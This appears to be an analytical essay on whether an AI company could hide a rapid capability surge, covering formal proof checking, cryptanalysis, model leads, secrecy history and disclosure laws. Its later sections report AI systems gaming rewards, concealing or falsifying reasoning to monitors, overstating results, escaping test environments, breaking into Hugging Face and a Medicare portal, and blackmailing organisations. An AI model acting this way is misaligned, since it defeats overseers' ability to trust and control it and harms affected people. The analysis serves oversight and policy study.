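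OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group had asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models, because this "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". These mathematicians were worried that secret research would succeed, whereas its critics usually expect it to go wrong or run out of ideas.

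### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean code in place of an ordinary paper, and reports that Alpöge still needed to understand parts of the mathematics better. Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before, a coincidence Alpöge called "terrible". People would have had good reason to hesitate if the company had asked them to take the proof on trust.

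Nobody had to take it on trust. One day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its public library of formal mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the four things they had to establish:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and number theory had examined it.
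2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland, an outside mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much of this on the day of the announcement and published the results as he went in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He confirmed that the main theorems assumed only Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because a dishonest proof could assume its own conclusion. The fastest full check took three minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

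A hidden project could have done nearly all of this alone. It could download Lean, Mathlib and the independent checkers like anyone else, and run them without telling anybody what it had proved. It would still rely on work that outsiders had done earlier and for other reasons.

That earlier work includes finding faults in Lean itself. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits described a bug that let a bogus proof pass, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's library. Lean's developers have since fixed it. The Riemann proof does not depend on the faulty version, because independent programs also accepted it, and two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. A project that wrote its own checker and kept it secret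 would have no outsiders looking for such bugs.

Definitions are a separate problem. Lean cannot tell whether a definition captures what mathematicians mean by a word. If someone defines "remarkable number" so badly that no number qualifies, Lean will accept a proof that all remarkable numbers are even. Sutherland added a safeguard against this, Radar Digital reports, by combining the proof with formal versions of two inequalities that are equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, applies to every positive whole number *n*:

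σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + *e*^*H* × ln *H*, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*. For *n* = 12, that sum is 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.3. The zeta function does not appear in this inequality, so a mistake in its definition could not make a false version pass.

The Riemann hypothesis is so famous that outsiders have already vetted its formal statement, though no one has proved it. A secret project that invented a new branch of mathematics would have to write its own definitions, with no outsiders to catch small errors in them.

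### Computers that check mathematics faster than people do

Until this year, few projects could rely on formal proofs, because experts took so long to translate an ordinary argument into Lean and AI systems did it badly. In May 2026 Meta announced that it had formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine.

By September, a group of Anthropic's AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the work was sound. Two months later, the company could do the same job in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast.

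Open science has sometimes checked long proofs slowly or unreliably. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced that he had proved the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which states that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages and was not formally verified until November 2026. That same month, the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. In the process, it found 96 minor errors that reviewers and readers had missed in 47 published papers.

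The usual argument for outside validation is now much weaker in mathematics, because a secret project with good AI systems and public software can check a long proof more thoroughly than a journal could a year ago.

### Attacks on codes

Codebreakers can usually check their own successes too. They set up a test version with a known secret, run the attack and see whether it recovers the secret. Factoring is even easier to check, because anyone can multiply the factors together.

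HAWK, the signature scheme that Anthropic's model attacked in July, was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength of a scheme that should take 2^128 steps to break reduces the attack to 2^64 steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

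HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Their decision was valuable confirmation of the attack because they were well placed to spot a flaw in the calculations behind it. An attack that needs 2^64 steps is too large for most people to run, so the computation it needs at full size has to be partly calculated.

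However, a hidden project would have had a strong reason not to seek their opinion. It could have kept quiet while governments and companies adopted HAWK, then used the attack. GCHQ and the NSA faced the same choice with their discoveries, but this attack took one researcher with an AI model less than three days of computing to find.

### Measuring progress in AI research

Forecasts of a capability surge depend on automated AI research, where a formal proof is rarely enough. For example, multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows takes about *n*^3 steps by the method taught in schools, and one of OpenAI's October results lowers the exponent to 9/4. For tables with 10,000 rows, that would mean about a billion steps instead of a trillion. Training an AI model consists largely of such multiplications.

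But the proof concerns how the work grows as the tables get larger. It leaves out a constant factor, which made earlier methods of this kind too slow for any table people use. To find out whether the new method would speed up training, a company would have to program it and time it.

A project can answer most questions in AI research without help from outsiders. If it has the chips, its developers can train one model with a new method and another without it, then compare the two.

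Two experiments from 2026 tested how well AI systems do such research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch's researchers could see this because they had measured the gains and knew what people had already achieved. A manager who read only the write-ups would have thought the results were much better. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so it is hard to say how much they would have discovered on their own.

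In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions with no published answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and the models have improved since July. The experiment nevertheless shows that an agent can do all the engineering for a study without producing one that experts in the subject will accept.

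In both cases, the people who caught the problem had an independent idea of what a good answer looked like. They did not have to be outsiders. A company could withhold one of its own recent discoveries from its AI systems, ask them to find it, and compare the results. But it would have no such comparison for its next discovery. It could tell that a new method was better than the old one, but not that the AI systems had missed something five times better.

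A project with thousands of AI researchers can also mistake luck for progress, even if they are all honest. Suppose 1,000 of them each test a change that does nothing, and chance moves the scores up or down with a standard deviation of one point. The luckiest change will probably appear to gain more than three points. The project can catch the mistake by repeating the test, which again requires chips but no outsiders. If it skips this step to save time, the errors compound. Twenty successive improvements of 10% would make a system 6.7 times better, but if each is really worth 5%, the system is only 2.7 times better.

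### When AI systems game the tests

Repeating a test doesn't help if the system has learned to pass it without doing the task well. Mills reports that companies train AI systems by rewarding them for passing tests, and that more capable systems become better at gaming those rewards. Some will bypass safety restrictions if doing so earns a higher score. People familiar with the most advanced internal models also told Mills that these models sometimes conceal their reasoning from human monitors or write them a false account of it.

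In August 2026, METR studied a serious case in which OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. If agents like these ran, graded and reported a project's experiments, its leaders would have little idea how fast the project was really progressing.

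The people who checked the Riemann proof ran their tests on an inert export of it, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. An AI company can try to separate its systems from their tests in the same way, but this is much harder because the systems may have helped write the tests and may run on the same computers as the tests.

Measurements that are relatively hard to game include how well a model predicts text it has never seen, provided it could not access that text beforehand, and how much it costs to train a model to a fixed standard. Open-ended assignments marked by another AI system are much easier to game. A secret project can therefore be fairly sure that its models are getting cheaper to train, but much less sure that their judgement is improving.

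Outsiders help here if they bring tests that the company has not used on its systems. A separate team inside the company could do the same, as long as its members did not suffer for disappointing results. Basil Rose's group at Harwell was in roughly this position when it disproved the ZETA claim.

### Laboratories that cannot keep up

Laboratory scientists already get ideas faster than they can test them. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk.

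These are the scientists' own impressions, and Google sells AI, but the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the backlogs. The study's conclusion that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing also follows from simple arithmetic. A laboratory that can test 12 ideas a month keeps up if it thinks of ten. If AI raises that number to 30, 216 ideas will be waiting after a year, enough for another 18 months of testing. AI can help by picking the most promising ideas first, but somebody still has to grow the cells or make the alloy to test them.

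A secret project could build its own laboratory and check its own results, as the weapons and fusion programmes did, but its experiments would take about as long as anyone else's. Some checks also require outsiders. For example, nobody can establish that a drug is safe for the public without giving it to many people.

### What remains a matter of judgement

A formal proof cannot establish that a result is new. Outsiders told Scientific American about the uncited recent work behind two of OpenAI's ten August results. A hidden project need not worry about giving credit, but it does need to know whether its AI systems are having original ideas or recombining other people's, because systems that only recombine ideas will slow down once they have used up the open literature.

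Companies can also misjudge what their own models will do next. In August, after Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic did not expect the techniques from that attempt to lead to a proof. It may have been right about those techniques, but an unreleased Claude proved the hypothesis 102 days later. The company could use Lean to confirm the proof, but no program could have predicted in August how soon it would come.

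### Which surges could happen without outsiders

How far a project can accelerate depends on how much of its time goes on checks that AI cannot speed up. Let *s* be the share of the original research time that these checks take, and suppose AI makes everything else *a* times faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *a*).

Suppose AI makes everything in a project except the checks a hundred times faster. If the checks originally took 1% of the project's time, the whole project would go about 50 times faster. If they took 20%, it would go less than five times faster, and if they took half, slightly less than twice as fast.

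Results in mathematics and codebreaking are among the easiest for a project to check for itself, since a computer can often verify them in minutes or hours. A surge in these fields could happen in complete secrecy, and outsiders might learn of it only when the project chose to publish or use its results. A surge in codebreaking would also give the project real power over others, while one in pure mathematics would give it much less unless the theorems turned out to have other uses.

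In AI research, the checks are training runs and experiments, which take chips and time. Better software can shorten them, so *s* need not stay fixed. A secret project could probably sustain a surge in efficiency, because falling costs are easy to measure and hard to fake. It could also improve its models at programming and other tasks with clear answers. For work that takes months and has no agreed standard of success, such as choosing a research programme, its own tests are much weaker evidence. A mistake there might not stop the surge, so the project could keep getting faster at what it measured while its leaders wrongly believed that everything else was improving at the same rate.

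Rapid progress in medicine, materials or biology would have to wait for laboratory experiments, even if the project's AI systems were far ahead of anything public. The project's lead in these fields would at first consist mostly of untested hypotheses.

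## How large a lead unreleased models have and how long it can be hidden

A company that secretly began a surge would start with whatever lead its unreleased models already gave it. For any one ability, its lead over people who depend on open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) is the sum of two gaps. The internal gap is the time from when the company has a model until the public can use one as good. The open-weight gap is the further time until an equally good open-weight model appears.

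Outsiders can measure the open-weight gap by testing both kinds of model, but they can only guess at the internal gap.

### How far internal models are ahead of public ones

In his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project on training AGI in secret, Kokotajlo guessed that a new ability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it. He did not explain how he reached that estimate. He had some experience to draw on from working at OpenAI until 2024, but that experience is now more than two years old, and the essay had been in his drafts for a year before he published it.

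The guess also covers only the time until a model is announced. OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, almost four months later.

In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a leading AI company. He estimated two and a half months, based on what insiders know about safety work, their models' abilities and training methods. Staff he asked at AI companies tended to give similar answers, though nobody has done a proper survey.

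The figure measures how useful inside information is for safety research, not how far ahead the internal models are. Buck also hears a good deal from friends at these companies, so an ordinary outsider would be further behind than he is. Employees learn little about rival companies and don't know everything about their own.

Buck's examples show how much the gap varies. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when the project already existed under another name. This probably overstates the gap, since the model was presumably still improving. Anthropic had not released its model Mythos when Buck wrote, but it had published test results a month after its staff began using it, so outsiders could know roughly what Mythos could do long before they could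 use it.

Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026 suggests that the gap has since widened. Her sources called the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones but gave no test scores or dates, so nobody can tell from this how many months the lead is. The sources are also anonymous, and some may exaggerate because they want development to slow down or want their employer's work to sound impressive. But neither company disputed the claim in the replies Mills quotes, and both have shown mathematical results from unreleased models that are consistent with it.

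Those results give only a minimum for how far ahead unreleased models are. If a company announces in November that an unreleased model produced a proof, the model existed by November but may have existed since the summer.

Buck thought that competition was shrinking the gap between unreleased and released models because it forced companies to release their best ones. He expected the gap to grow again if one company's AI systems sped up its research so much that it no longer feared its rivals. Mills describes how the gap could also grow if companies held models back because they could not make them safe enough to release. Competition does little to stop this if the leading companies all have the same problem.

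The evidence supports a lead of several months for some unreleased models, and the lead may now be longer. The evidence is too weak for a more precise figure.

### How far open-weight models are behind

The measurements are much better for this question. Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models over the first five months of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks each kind of model can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures. A separate comparison used 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions that are not publicly available.

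| Analysis | Date | What it compares | Open-weight gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | A score combining many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter test |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | 2026 | When each kind of model first reached a given score | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private ones | 2026 | The same | 8 to 10 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed in METR's tests | 4.4 months |
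| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | A score combining many benchmarks | 93 days, or 177 for the best American model |

Epoch's method somewhat favors open-weight models. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of its data. It counted the open-weight model as level if that model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the gap grows from four months to six.

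This agrees well with the four to six months that the 17-benchmark comparison found on public tests. Epoch's figure seems to conflict only with that comparison's result on private tests. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark or let its questions leak into the training data, and developers of open-weight models seem to do this more. Epoch acknowledges that its estimate may be too low for this reason.

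But eight to ten months may be too high. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for open-weight models, to keep their questions from the Chinese developers. A badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI has also had access to some of the supposedly private questions. And because testers try more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to pass a threshold early by luck.

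Mozilla's figure is another reason for doubt. The 17-benchmark comparison counts METR's tasks as private, yet Mozilla found a gap of only 4.4 months on them. So far there is no good reason to dismiss Mozilla's result, although it campaigns for open software and would like the gap to be small.

In Raschka's figures, the gap depends a lot on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had come out two days earlier and was already almost six months behind.

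Raschka and Epoch both warn that their comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the lead of unreleased models over released ones has to be added to the open-weight gap. Kokotajlo estimates that lead at three to nine months. Adding it to an open-weight gap of three to ten months gives a total lead of six to 19 months. The upper end is unlikely to be typical because it combines the longest estimates of both gaps.

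Open-weight models are also not quite open science. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included all the training data information that a common definition of open-source AI requires. Buck notes that these models probably learned a lot by distillation from closed ones. Their developers may therefore be further behind in methods than the models' scores suggest.

A lead in months also implies a difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model with a 4.4-month lead can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long, and a model with a year's lead can complete tasks about four and a half times as long. If a surge shortened the doubling time to two months, a model with a year's lead could complete tasks 64 times as long.

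### How the Soviet Union hid 65,000 people's work

To hide such a lead, a company would have to keep it from several audiences, some much harder to fool than others. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for more than 20 years, at a time when few outsiders were looking for it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a harder test of secrecy because it was enormous and foreign governments were watching for it. Smithson estimates that it employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities. Yet no senior member defected to the West until 1989, 18 years after the leadership ordered the programme's major expansion.

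The state controlled nearly every way the secret could have leaked. Staff entered the programme through four levels of clearance and signed a new secrecy agreement at each. Many lived in closed cities that weren't on any map. Only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad, and no newspaper would have printed a complaint. From outside, the laboratories looked much like ordinary ones, and many also made medicines and veterinary products for sale. A well-known AI company selling a modest model would have similar cover for a covert project.

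An accident almost exposed the programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth within a year, and the US government raised its suspicions publicly in 1980 but could not prove them. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented the meat story to scientists in the United States, some of whom found it plausible. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. An international team then interviewed families in the city, and in 1994 it published evidence that the victims had been downwind of the site.

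Outsiders therefore suspected the truth for over a decade without being able to act on it. They could be equally unable to act on a true rumour that a company's internal AI had made an enormous leap, especially if the company had an innocent explanation ready.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He told British intelligence that the programme was far larger than Western governments had believed, revealing more than they had learned from years of watching from outside. The British and American governments raised it privately with Moscow, and the public heard little for some time. A government that discovers a secret project may prefer not to disclose it.

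### How news gets out of AI companies

AI companies cannot do most of what the Soviet state did to keep people quiet. Their employees travel, change jobs and know journalists. Buck says he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, and that researchers sometimes tell him what seem to be important trade secrets.

Ideas are harder to protect than models. A company can guard the file that holds a model's parameters, but RAND points out that research insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Compartmentalisation protects them better but somewhat hinders the organisation's work. Buck has heard that when OpenAI kept o1's training method to itself, it wrongly assumed other companies already knew it. If so, a company may not know that it has a valuable secret.

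Public resignations show that insiders are worried, but they are less useful for estimating a lead, because a former employee who discloses technical details may face a lawsuit. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

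Anonymous sources have said more. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of AI model behaviour that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many had not become public. Some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Her report on unreleased models followed two months later. The companies evidently could not hide that a large internal gap exists, though they have not disclosed its size.

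### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case of late disclosure involves an AI agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the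 agent had seen patients' records.

Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for how it had responded.

83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days, because it found the incident only by searching old records. For at least the other 29 days, it knew but had not told Services Australia. Faster reporting could have removed only the second delay.

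The agency began investigating only after it saw the email. A hidden project whose agent did the same thing would have had no reason to send an email, and the breach might have stayed unnoticed much longer. Even if the agency had found the intrusion on its own, it would have had to work out who was responsible.

### What disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on what developers of the most advanced models must disclose. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a report before it makes a new model available to third parties. A company that never offers a model to outsiders does not have to publish this report, which is a serious gap in the law if Anthropic and OpenAI do decide to keep their best models internal.

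Other parts of SB 53 do cover internal use. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says they may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The California Legislature's analysis says they must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

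The public cannot read those summaries, because developers submit them confidentially and the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. A few state officials may therefore learn that a company considers an internal model dangerous. But they might not learn how far ahead of public models it is, because the summaries describe risks and need not include test scores.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on these incidents, but it will combine the cases and remove the companies' names.

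New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and that a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it had hidden an incident might hurt it more.

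Suppose the Medicare breach had counted as a critical incident, which is doubtful because it exposed no patients' records, and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August. California would have required a report by 27 August, 69 days after the breach, and New York by 15 August, 57 days after it. Both dates are earlier than 10 September, but most of the delay would have remained because the deadlines run only from the day the company discovers the breach. The reports would also have gone to American state officials, who might not have told Australia.

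The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could notice something a company left out of its own reports. But an auditor can check whether a company follows its safety plan without measuring its lead, and several forecasters expect the most important surge to begin before 2028.

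Kokotajlo has proposed that companies publish what their best internal models can do, but none of these duties would require that. They also work only on developers that regulators know about. Regulators can penalize a closed project for not filing its reports, but they wouldn't know that a hidden project had any to file.

### Whether AI workers keep secrets better

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* relies partly on the idea that AI workers need not know or disclose as much as human workers. Kokotajlo makes a similar comparison, using two Google projects that became public in 2018 after employees objected to them: Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. A project that automated its research could involve far fewer people than either.

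A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that nobody talks.

| People who know | Secret lasts three months | Secret lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 93% | 74% |
| 300 | 47% | 5% |
| 3,000 | Less than 0.1% | Practically zero |

If a surge took only three months, a project with 30 informed people would probably finish it before anyone talked, while one with 3,000 would almost certainly not. In reality, each person's chance of talking is not independent of the others', since a frightening discovery might move several people to speak at once. It also depends on what happens to those who speak. Kokotajlo expects company leaders to let the president in on the secret, so that he would see a whistleblower as a traitor rather than a witness.

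No AI company has yet tested this by running a major project that only a few dozen people know about. Both of Mills's reports came from companies where many people still know what the best models can do. The leaks so far therefore show that human staff talk, as the argument for AI workers predicts.

The other half of the argument, that AI workers would be discreet and easy to control, looks much weaker. Mills reports that OpenAI agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and that models at the leading companies have set up message boards, broken out of test environments and tried to avoid monitoring. In some experiments, models have blackmailed the organisation they were working for or blown the whistle on it. The public also learned a good deal about what an unreleased OpenAI model could do from July's attack on Hugging Face.

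Most of these agents were pursuing a task too persistently, and none seems to have been trying to expose its developer. None of the incidents is known to have revealed a training method. But they happened because the companies run their agents so many times, so a project's secret could be at risk even if each agent were far more reliable than any employee. If a project ran a billion tasks and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an incident that outsiders noticed, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 63%.

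A project can reduce this danger by cutting its agents off from the internet. Security researchers told Mills that simple fixes would have prevented parts of the Hugging Face incident, but other researchers and executives doubted that companies could anticipate every way around a barrier, because models find methods no person would think of. A secret project might accept some isolation more readily than a company whose agents have to work on the open web. But it would have to get the isolation right from the start, whereas OpenAI could improve its controls after a public failure.

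Replacing people with AI systems would therefore probably reduce deliberate leaks and increase accidental ones. Accidental leaks reveal less, because outsiders may see that something has gone wrong without learning what the project was doing, as happened at Sverdlovsk. They would still give investigators a place to start, but a project that needed only a few more months of secrecy might finish before the investigation did.
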